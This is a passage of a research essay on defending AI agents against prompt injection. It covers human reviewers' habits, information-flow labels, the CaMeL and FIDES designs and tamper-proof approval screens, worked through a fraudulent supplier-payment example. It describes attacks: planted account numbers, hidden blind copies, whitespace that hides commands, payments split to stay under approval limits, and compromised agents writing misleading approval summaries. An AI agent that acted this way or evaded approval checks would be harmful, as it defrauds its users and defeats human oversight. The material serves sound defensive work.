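Experienced developers don't try to check everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put most of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and used several shortcuts to keep the reviewing manageable.

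Many developers assumed that an agent with a good plan had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd. When the subject was new to them, they often accepted the agent's claims without checking them. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed.

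How carefully the developers checked depended on what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on their knowledge of it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern when they interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment. These users said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task seemed unimportant or when the system had done well so far.

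One of the programmers in the experiment also said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem worth much effort. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers would have been more careful with their own code. But people judge the stakes partly by how a request looks, and an attacker can make a serious request look minor. For example, by describing a new account number as routine, the payment assistant encourages the officer to give it less attention.

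The shortcuts work reasonably well against honest mistakes but are much weaker against a compromised agent. The agent may have departed from a sound plan after reading the attacker's text, and its summary may not mention this. Passing tests are better evidence because ordinary software runs them, but some developers also let the agent write the tests. Two agents that read the same planted text may agree because it misled both.

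### When supervising an agent helped

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of human supervision. Dark patterns are web designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, doing the other eight. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

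Tang and colleagues write that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trap when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. Their table shows an improvement in ten tasks, no difference in four and a worse result in two, so the 14 must include the ties. Some of the improvements are large. People who worked alone avoided the pre-ticked box 33% of the time, and supervisors avoided it 80% of the time. For a question with confusing wording, the rates were 45% and 82%. Each of these percentages is based on only about 11 people.

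The comparison is between a person alone and a person with an agent, so the agent accounts for part of the difference. In a separate test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the traps and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. Supervisors did worst in those five tasks, avoiding the trap between 25% and 82% of the time. Results were often poor when the agent left the decision to a person, although in four of the five tasks supervisors still did better than people who worked alone.

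Supervisors often avoided a trap without noticing it. They ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They reported noticing fewer manipulations than people who worked alone, because they tended to look only at what the agent had selected. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said about the products on a page.

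This is partly encouraging, because a person doesn't need to understand an attack to stop it. Vague unease is enough if rejecting the action has few consequences. In the experiment it had none, whereas a finance officer who rejects a payment still has an invoice to settle. The traps were also aimed at human shoppers, and nobody had compromised Operator, so its account of its own actions was honest. The experiment shows that a careful agent and a cautious person can do well together, but we can learn little from it about a person whose agent is working for an attacker.

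### Why rare threats are easier to miss

People who search images for a target, as baggage screeners do with X-rays, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the targets are just as visible. In experiments with email, people also caught a smaller share of phishing messages when phishing was rare.

One cause is a shift in how much evidence people demand before they act. Suppose that a fraction *p* of requests is dangerous, and let *L* be how many times likelier a request is to look the way it does if it is dangerous than if it is harmless. Rejecting the request makes sense when

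*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless rejection / cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly rejecting a request, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is about 1, so the reviewer should reject anything that looks even slightly more like an attack than like normal work. If only one request in 100,000 is dangerous, the reviewer should reject a request only if it looks about 100 times more like an attack than like normal work. A sensible reviewer who learns that attacks are rare will therefore approve requests they would once have rejected, and will miss a larger share of attacks.

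The other cause is that people look less carefully. A screener who almost never finds anything spends less time on each bag, and a developer who has approved fifty harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it. Even strong evidence of a problem doesn't help then, because the developer hasn't seen it.

Either cause could explain why the testers in Anthropic's study went from blocking 17% of dangerous commands to blocking 5%, but the two would affect harmless commands differently. Suppose the testers began by blocking 3% of harmless commands, as ordinary users did. If they had only come to demand more evidence before blocking a command, then under the standard statistical model of such judgements they would have ended up blocking about 0.5% of harmless ones. If they still blocked 3%, they had lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic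 published no figures on how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so we can't tell which happened. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because reminding people that attacks happen does little good if they no longer read the prompt.

The programming experiment provides weak evidence that caution fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that those 11 cases came from only six people. Over the whole experiment, participants did equally well whether the visible failure came before the silent defect or after it.

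A larger change came after participants saw the results of their first three tasks: they had fixed 28% of silent defects before then, and fixed 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often, but they better understood what they found. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result fits the idea that people find more problems when they expect them.

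Rarity does a poor job of explaining the differences between the four experiments.

| Study | What people had to notice or avoid | How often it occurred | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | Once per session | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Signs of a compromised agent | In every task | 8.6% to 25%, depending on the warning |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A defect that passed the checks | In one task out of three | 39% |
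| Tang and colleagues | A manipulative web page, while supervising an agent | In every task | 25% to 100%, depending on the task |

The lowest rate comes from HAT-Lab, where every task contained an attack. Participants couldn't know this and probably relied on their everyday experience of AI, in which attacks hardly ever happen. So how often people expect attacks may matter more than how often attacks occur. But expectation can't explain why programmers in a single experiment fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. How hard a problem is to see seems to matter more than either expectation or frequency.

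Problems were far more common in all four experiments than in an ordinary working week, which matters a great deal when applying the results to real work. Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and a finance officer could approve payments for years without meeting an attack. The officer may well catch a smaller share of attacks than people did in the laboratory, even when the requests are equally hard to judge, although having real money at stake tends to raise the catch rate. A fixed routine, such as comparing every account number with the supplier's file, depends less on expecting an attack, but the officer still has to do the comparison properly after hundreds of numbers that matched.

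## Which decisions should reach a person at all?

Most account numbers that a finance officer compares with the supplier's file will match, and many belong to payments that no outsider could have influenced. Checking those takes attention without stopping fraud. Current products add to the load because they usually request approval based on the type of action. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), coding agents typically require approval for terminal commands, access to files outside the current project, and destructive actions such as deleting files. Such a rule treats a payment to an account in the company's own records the same as a payment to an account number that arrived by email this morning.

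Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, can distinguish these two payments. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and uses that record to decide whether an action may go ahead. A person needs to step in only when an action fails the check.

### How trust labels spread

Every piece of data carries a trust label from the moment a tool fetches it. In the simplest version, the officer's request and the company's order records are trusted, and an email that anyone could have sent is untrusted. The label also lists who may read the data.

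When the system derives new data from old, it works out the new label from the old ones. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

where the symbol ⊔, called the join, stands for the stricter combination of the two. Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. A list of readers shrinks to the people who appear on both lists, so if Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

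Language models make this harder, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output. The usual solution is to assume that all of them did. Once the assistant has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, including its tool calls. Ordinary software keeps the labels, so planted text can't change them even if it completely fools the model.

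### Two rules for tool calls

Each tool has a rule that sets which labels it accepts. Kolluri and colleagues use two rules, which they consider enough for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action:** the system permits a call if the decision to make it arose from trusted material only, and if every argument that needs to be trusted is trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the system permits a call that sends data out if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

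Tools that only fetch information need no rule. Payments, deletions and similar actions must satisfy the trusted-action rule. A tool that sends messages can satisfy either rule. The assistant may send a summary of some emails to a colleague who received all of them, even if one contained planted instructions, because the colleague learns nothing they weren't allowed to know. It may send confidential data to an outsider only if trusted material led to that decision, for example because the user asked for it.

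The permitted-flow rule limits what data an attacker can extract, though the attacker can still influence the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* adds the precaution of blocking messages that contain an untrusted link, since a link can carry data to whoever runs the website.

### The payment case under these rules

The officer asks the assistant to settle this week's invoices, and at that point everything the model has read is trusted. The assistant then reads the supplier's email, which is untrusted, and proposes paying the new account. The decision rests partly on untrusted material, so the call breaks the trusted-action rule. The system holds the payment and asks the officer. It would do so whatever the model had written, because the check uses only the labels, not the note calling the change routine.

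The system would also have held the payment if the email had been genuine, because the rule applies to any payment that an outsider could have influenced. Such payments are far more common than fraudulent ones. Nearly all invoices arrive by email, so this simple design would send the officer nearly every payment, and the labels would have saved no work.

Experiments show the same problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that a basic agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo when nothing checked its calls. The figure fell to 37.5% when software blocked every call that broke a rule and no person could override it. *APPA* (2026) describes agents in this position as stranded by labels that only get stricter. To cut the number of requests, a designer has to let the agent use the email without letting the model that makes the decisions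 read it.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them and stores the quarantined model's output in named variables, which the planner can refer to by name without seeing their contents.

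In the payment case, the planner might decide to read the new emails, have the quarantined model extract an invoice number and an account number from each, and pass both to the payment tool as variables. The software fills in the real values only when it makes the call. Planted instructions in an email may corrupt the extracted values, but they can't make the planner call another tool.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, combines this pattern with labels. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL's planner writes the whole task as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. An interpreter (software that runs a program line by line) then executes it, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a rule before each tool call. The program can contain branches, such as "if there is an invoice, prepare a payment".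 Untrusted data can affect which branch the agent takes but can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

FIDES, the system Microsoft researchers built for *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if showing it would make the planner's later decisions untrusted. The planner can open a hidden result when it has to, such as to carry out a to-do list, but its decisions count as untrusted from then on.

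FIDES can also let a little untrusted information through. The planner can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. A yes or no leaves no room for planted instructions, so a company may decide to allow actions based on it.

A payment assistant could use this to ask which of the company's open orders an email refers to, and then take the amount and account number from the company's own records. An attacker could at worst influence which genuine order the company pays. Honest invoices would go through without a request to the officer, who would hear only about emails that give a different account number. But the researchers left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so it is unclear how well this works in practice.

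### Why the arguments need checking too

Keeping the planner away from the email creates a new danger. The system trusts the planner's decision to pay because the planner has read nothing untrusted, but the account number in the variable still comes from the attacker. The system will ask the officer only if the payment tool's rule covers the account number.

In the FIDES experiments, the rule for sending money checked only the decision and ignored the labels on the arguments. A payment to the fraudulent account could therefore go through without anyone seeing a request for approval, although the cruder design would have stopped it. The AgentDojo results don't reveal this weakness because the attack in those tests planted instructions to call particular tools, and an invoice that is correct except for its account number contains no instructions.

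Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter rule, which they write in a logic for describing sequences of events:

**AG**(*send money* ⇒ ¬(*recipient tainted* ∨ *amount tainted*))

**AG** means "at every step of every possible run", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted data. So the agent must never send money if untrusted data supplied the recipient or the amount. Most companies would have to take the amount from the purchase order rather than the invoice, because otherwise every emailed invoice would fail the check again.

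Their system, CaMeLoT, checks rules like this against the planner's program before any tool runs, and it can also check the order of events. In one of their examples, a security team lets an agent disconnect computers from the network only with approval from the staff who handle incidents. If the agent's program has no approval step, CaMeLoT rejects it and tells the planner what is missing. A company could similarly require a person to confirm any new account before the agent pays it. The software can verify that this step took place, but not that the person paid attention.

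### Giving the agent less to decide

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the more general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they recommend building agents that can do less. Their six patterns, two of which appear above, differ in what an attacker can still achieve with planted text.

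| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
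| Dual model | The planner has the tools and a quarantined model does the reading | Corrupt the values the quarantined model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the model's input once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before the removal |

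The map-reduce pattern suits part of the payment case. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. One model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing an ordinary invoice.

The patterns reduce the number of approval requests by taking decisions away from the agent. If an assistant has no tool for editing supplier records, it can't propose changing one, and the officer never has to judge the proposal. Somebody then has to do that work another way. This seems to me a small drawback for a task as repetitive as paying invoices, but it is a much larger one for an assistant meant to handle whatever its user asks.

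Rules on tool calls also work only if a call's arguments show what it will do. A payment tool has an account field that a rule can check. Some agents instead operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a click at a given position might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. If the assistant pays suppliers by clicking through the bank's website, a rule has no account field to check.

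Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents without using any rules on data. Their planner writes a program with branches for each situation it predicts. These programs average about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. The plan stopped planted instructions from adding new actions, but an attacker could still use a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement to steer the agent down a branch written for real notices. A company that wants to use labels for payments should therefore give the assistant a proper payment tool.

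### Measuring how often a person has to step in

Early tests made label-based systems look less useful because they counted every blocked task as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the comparison was unfair because the unprotected agents in those tests acted without asking anyone, whereas real products ask a person before most consequential actions. They propose two measures that count the person's work.

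One is the total number of human interventions on tasks that the agent completes. The other is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* interventions each:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* interventions) / (all tasks)

With *k* = 0, the task completion rate (TCR) is the share of tasks that the agent finishes alone. Kolluri and colleagues compute both measures from runs without attacks and assume that the person approves every request. The measures therefore describe workload, not how many attacks succeed.

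The AgentDojo test compared four agent designs. A basic agent asked for approval of every consequential action. A second version used labels and asked only when a call broke a rule. FIDES also hid untrusted data in variables. Prudentia, a new design built on FIDES, told the planner about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them, and required the planner to give a reason before opening a variable.

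| Design | Interventions, o3-mini | Completed with none, o3-mini | Interventions, GPT-5 | Completed with none, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With OpenAI's o3-mini model, interventions fell from 48.2 for the basic agent to 32.4 with labels and 18.8 with FIDES. Adding labels did not reduce the number of completed tasks, because the agent did the same work and the system only dropped requests that were unnecessary under the rules. The share of tasks completed without any intervention rose from 24.3% for the basic agent to 59.1% for Prudentia.

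Much of that rise comes from tasks that needed a single approval. If the person may step in once per task, the basic agent completes 54.4% of tasks and Prudentia 66.1%, so the gap between them shrinks from 35 percentage points to 12. A user who runs one task at a time might hardly notice the difference, but someone who supervises dozens of agents would notice it a great deal, because the avoided interruptions add up.

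Counting interventions only on completed tasks can make an agent that fails often look better than it is. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 interventions but completed only 56% of tasks even with unlimited help, compared with 72% for the basic agent. Prudentia needed 23.8 interventions with the same model and completed 42.5% of tasks without help, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. Prudentia's advantage seems to depend on a planner good enough to use the rules. It also costs more to run, at roughly 3.9 US cents per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels.

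The newest of these models, GPT-5, is more than a year old and gave Prudentia its best result, so current models might need even less help. No independent group seems to have repeated the intervention counts. The closest attempt is *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which applies the FIDES rules to AgentDojo using separate software, but it uses GPT-4o and measures security and completed tasks rather than interventions.

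### Tasks where the plan can't come first

Evidence from harder tasks is less encouraging. *AgentDyn* (2026) presents 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent must revise its plan and follow helpful instructions from third parties. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model in AgentDyn's tests. No attacks succeeded against it either, but an agent that does nothing would get the same security score. *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each set of tasks, so part of the failure may come from missing rules rather than from the design.

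In many ordinary jobs, the user wants the agent to act on an outsider's instructions, as when they forward a customer's request and say "please sort this out". AgentDojo has such tasks too, and they explain many of FIDES's failures in banking, where the agent often had to read a file and follow the instructions in it. No label can settle whether the agent should follow them, because that depends on whether the user trusts whoever wrote the file. This decision does need a person, and the system can present it to them in two ways.

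### Endorsement or approval

For the email with a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement replaces ten approvals because the system asks the person before the planner opens the email. If the person vouches for the email, the system relabels it as trusted. Under approval, the planner opens the email first, so its later decisions are untrusted and each of the ten actions needs permission.

Prudentia lets the planner choose between the two. If no consequential action will follow, it can open the data without asking for endorsement. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. The planner reasoned that it would only be displaying information, so it opened the variables and finished without any requests to the user. Leaving this choice to the model seems reasonable, because it has read nothing untrusted when it chooses. Even a bad choice can't let through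 an action that breaks a rule, since the software enforces the rules separately.

Under endorsement, an attacker who sends an email with nine legitimate tasks and one harmful one has to fool the person only once, while they are looking at a document and before they have seen a specific action. With approval, the person sees the harmful action separately, along with its recipient or account number, but it may be the eighth request in a row, and they may have stopped reading.

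Approval has a further advantage when an attack needs several actions. If a person would catch each harmful request with probability *c*, independently of the others, they would miss all *n* requests with probability (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *c* is one in five, an attack that needs three approvals would succeed about half the time, and one that needs a single endorsement would succeed four times in five. The real difference is probably smaller, because someone who has believed a false story once tends to go on believing it.

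Endorsement works best on small pieces of data. The quarantined model can put the new account number in a separate variable, and the officer could then vouch for that number alone after calling the supplier, leaving the rest of the email untrusted. Endorsing a whole email to save time makes sense when the sender is a close colleague and none of the jobs could do much harm, but makes little sense when the email comes from outside the company and asks for money.

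Kolluri and colleagues considered a similar shortcut for confidential data, in which the person would agree once that the agent may share a document more widely. They left it out because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Whether a payment is appropriate also depends heavily on the situation, which is a reason for a person to keep approving payments one at a time.

### What the guarantee assumes

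*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that none of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded with the rules switched on, compared with 152 successes against the basic agent without them. The researchers reached zero after setting aside a few cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes, such as calls that the rules had blocked and attacks that only changed the agent's wording. Unlike a filter that spots most attacks, the rules don't depend on recognising them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one system-level defence against attacks that adapt to it and found that few succeeded, but the results are preliminary and don't yet cover CaMeL.

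The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct. The FIDES researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where every attack would come from. A company has to guess, and it might trust emails from a longtime supplier whose address the mail server can verify. A fraudster who has broken into that supplier's mailbox would pass the same check. The company's own records cause a similar problem. If somebody copied a false account number into the supplier file, and the system treats the file as trusted, every later payment to that account satisfies the rules.

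Kolluri and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover a malicious tool that returns planted text labelled as trusted. It also does not cover attacks that arrive in the user's own messages, for example in a supplier's email that the officer pastes in.

Some leaks and deceptions remain possible even when the labels and tools are sound. An attacker who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about confidential data. Planted text can also distort an answer without triggering any action, for instance by making a summary recommend a particular hotel. No rule on tool calls will stop this, but the summary is still labeled as untrusted, and the system could show that label on the screen.

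The rules also don't catch ordinary mistakes by the model. If the assistant misreads the officer's request and pays the same order twice, the call still passes, because the decision is trusted and the account comes from the company's records. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that labels can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. A company will therefore also want some plain business rules, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above a certain amount. Those approval requests are in addition to the ones counted in the AgentDojo tests.

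The weakest assumption is that a human reviewer will stop an agent's harmful calls. The user studies contradict this, since people often approved or overlooked what they should have caught. Yet Kolluri and colleagues write that no attack can succeed in their AgentDojo tests, and one of their reasons is that a human would review and stop any harmful call that breaks a rule. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the value of approval varies with workload, interface, familiarity and time, and that if people approve as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.

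Sending reviewers fewer requests should help somewhat. If the number of harmless requests falls from 48 to 19 and the number of attacks stays the same, each remaining request is about two and a half times as likely to be an attack, and a sensible reviewer would demand less evidence before rejecting one. The officer may also have time to ring the supplier. But in the payment case the labels can only ensure that the request reaches the officer. If the officer then believes the note about a routine change, the company still loses the money.

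## How can an approval request be made trustworthy?

The officer reads the note about a routine change because the company lets the assistant write on the approval screen. Ordinary software can instead generate the screen from the payment the assistant has proposed. But the officer then depends on that software, and an attacker could take control of it, as happened with similar software in a theft in 2025.

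### The Bybit theft

On the night of 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the large cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, logged on to approve what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts, according to a New York Times report published in The Star as *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). Thirty minutes later his chief financial officer called to tell him about the hack. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

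The Bybit account needed several signatures. Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery* recounts that Zhou and two other executives approved the transfer. They used the website of Safe{Wallet}, a service for multi-signer accounts. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that attackers had compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and changed the website's code. The page displayed a legitimate transaction while the hardware signing device received a malicious one. The signers approved it without checking the full details on the device.

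The theft involved no AI agent, but the executives were in much the same position as the finance officer. They gave genuine signatures based on false information on a screen. Having several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same page. In a statement published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), Safe promised to lead an effort to make transactions easier to verify, which it called a challenge for the whole industry. That suggests even a careful signer would have found the details hard to check.

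### Older ideas behind a safe request

Operating-system designers have long used a trusted path, a direct channel between the user and the system's security functions. Under NIST's glossary definition, untrusted software can't imitate this channel. For example, ordinary programs can't intercept Ctrl+Alt+Delete, so a Windows user who presses it before logging in can trust that the login screen that follows is real. An agent's chat window is not a trusted path, because the agent writes in it.

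A related requirement for digital signatures is "what you see is what you sign". The text on the screen must mean the same as the data the signature covers. At Bybit, the text on the screen did not match the data that was signed.

European payment law applies both ideas to bank transfers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that requires strong authentication for an online payment must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and produce a code that works only for that combination. The bank may accept the code only once, and it must protect the displayed information from tampering. If the officer approved a payment to the supplier's old account, an attacker couldn't use the code to pay a new one. The rule does not help if the officer approves the new account, wrongly believing that it belongs to the supplier.

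These ideas lead to five requirements for an agent's approval requests.

### A fixed rule triggers the request

If a compromised agent could decide when to ask for approval, it would avoid asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a policy in which the agent asks a person when its confidence is low. This may catch ordinary confusion, but planted text can make an agent confidently wrong. A rule in software outside the model, such as "ask before any payment to a new account", doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

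The agent also must not be able to bypass the rule. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a coding agent whose changes need approval before they join a project. If the agent can use the merge credential, it can call the merge function directly and skip the approval. The payment assistant should therefore hold no bank credentials. A separate payment service should hold them and pay only after approval.

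Attackers can also look for actions just outside the rule. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested an agent that split a large payment into pieces, each too small to need approval. It succeeded every time until the researchers added a limit on the total. Their default limit requires a new approval request once a user's agents pass five actions or $200 in ten minutes.

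### Ordinary software writes the text

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and a compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. If the agent writes the approval request, it can leave out the copy, and the user won't see it. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU, which runs on a separate computer between the agent and its tools. It fills in the approval screen from the tool call, so the screen's title shows both recipients.

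A request that copies the arguments can still mislead the user, because the attacker may have chosen them for that purpose. Thousands of blank characters can push a harmful command out of view, and an argument's name can imitate one of the screen's own labels. ASU collapses and flags the blank characters, and keeps names chosen by the agent in a separate part of the screen. It also marks the agent's explanation as untrusted and hides it until the user opens it.

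Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. They simulated an approver who always compared the screen with the task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% of the time with ASU. The attacks that still succeeded with ASU all used actions that needed no approval. A second simulated approver believed the agent's text whenever it was available. For that approver, ASU reduced the success rate only when the researchers removed the agent's explanation, and the rate then fell from 54% to 5%.

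Tests with simulated approvers show that an accurate screen doesn't help someone who decides from the agent's explanation, which is a good reason to leave the explanation out of payment requests. These tests don't measure how often real people would catch the attacks.

### The screen shows where each value came from

Even if the approval screen is accurate, it gives the officer no reason to doubt an account number that the attacker chose unless it also shows where the number came from. A system that keeps trust labels already has most of the information needed to show this.

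Where the data in an approval request came from sometimes matters more than the values the request shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

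Hossain and colleagues designed an approval request for such cases. It quotes the user's original instruction, lists the exact action and states the combined effect, all in one place. Here, the effect is that the attachment, which contains material from raw invoice rows, would go to the auditor. Each statement links to recorded events so that the user can check it. The software takes these facts from its own record of tool calls, never from the agent's account. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed the rest, so an action may still be unsafe even if the request contains no worrying statement.

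### One approval covers one action

An agent that gets approval for one payment must not be able to make a different one. Software can prevent this with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from data. Let Δ be the complete action, including the tool, the account, the amount and every other argument. The gateway computes

*h* = H(Δ)

where H is a function that in practice gives a different result if even one digit changes. In simplified form, the officer's device then signs

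*c* = H(*h*, approval number, nonce)

where the nonce is a random value that the system uses only once. The gateway keeps its own copy of Δ and carries out that copy, whatever the agent sends afterwards. It then marks the approval as used. An approval that nobody uses expires, because the officer's reasons may be out of date by next week.

In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent with approval for a whole session could always change the arguments afterwards or use the approval twice. Neither attack worked when the approval covered a digest of the action. Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten frameworks for building agents and could measure whether approval was bound to the action in eight. In four of those eight, something could still change the action after approval.

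Single-use approvals need care when connections fail. Biometric Update describes a case in which a request system saves a request but times out before replying. If the agent repeats the identical request, the system returns the original tracking number rather than a new one. A payment service needs the same behaviour, or it could pay an invoice twice when a reply is lost.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* applies the same principle to coding agents in a sandbox. It recommends that a user approve every instance of an action that would break the isolation, such as a network connection. It rejects "allow-once / run-many" as inadequate, since the first connection might fetch a harmless file and the second might send out company secrets. Approving each instance means more requests, and NVIDIA warns that repeated approval makes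 people careless. It therefore recommends a short list of permitted destinations, so that fewer connections need a decision.

The European payment rule makes a similar compromise. Banks must use strong authentication when a customer adds or changes a trusted payee, but may skip it for later payments to that payee. ASU also allows standing permissions, but limits the number of uses and the total amount, and always fixes the recipient and account. These permissions still carry a risk. In one simulated attack, a careless approver let the agent pay a new recipient 30% of the time without standing permissions and 70% of the time with them, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

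### The agent cannot give the confirmation

If the agent controls the user's browser, it may be able to click the approve button itself. If approval means replying "yes" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can approve. The confirmation should therefore require something the agent can't reach, such as a passkey, a secret key that stays on the user's device and signs only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. A one-time code gives less protection, because the user may type it where the agent can read it, and an ordinary code isn't tied to a specific action.

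In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approving requests on a separate phone worked about as well as approving them through a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer. Results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and the three differences came from standing permissions, which only the phone version offered. But the simulated attackers never took over the computer's display, so the tests didn't measure the phone's main benefit, which is protection against that kind of attack. A company that worries about malicious code on employees' computers therefore still has a good reason to pay for the second device.

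The phone needs a trustworthy display too. A passkey signs data without showing it, so the user sees only what the web page displays. An attacker who controlled that page could show one payment and have the phone sign another, much as happened at Bybit. Kodathala and colleagues assume in their proofs for ASU that the page accurately shows what the phone will sign.

### The payment request, written two ways

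In the payment case, the assistant might write this:

> Invoice 4471 from Harlow Packaging is ready to pay. The amount is £18,400 and it matches the purchase order. Harlow has made a routine update to its bank details, which I've included. It's due today. Approve?

Software that follows the five requirements would produce something closer to this:

| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for this request | The account is not in the supplier file | Company payment rule |
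| Your instruction | "Settle this week's invoices" | You, 6 October |
| Payee | Harlow Packaging | Supplier file |
| Amount | £18,400.00 | Purchase order 2093 |
| Account on file | 00-14-27, 53310872 | Supplier file, last paid 3 September |
| **Account in this payment** | **00-63-09, 71845526** | **Email from accounts@harlow-packaging.example, 6 October, 09:14** |
| Supplier's phone number | 01632 960147 | Supplier file |
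| What you are approving | This payment, once, before 17:00 today | Company payment rule |

To approve the payment, the officer uses a passkey on their phone, where the same details appear.

The second version puts the two account numbers side by side and shows that the new one came from an email. It doesn't call the payment suspicious, and it would look the same if the supplier really had changed banks. The phone number comes from the supplier file because a fraudster could have put a false one in the email.

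### Passing a limited permission to the payment service

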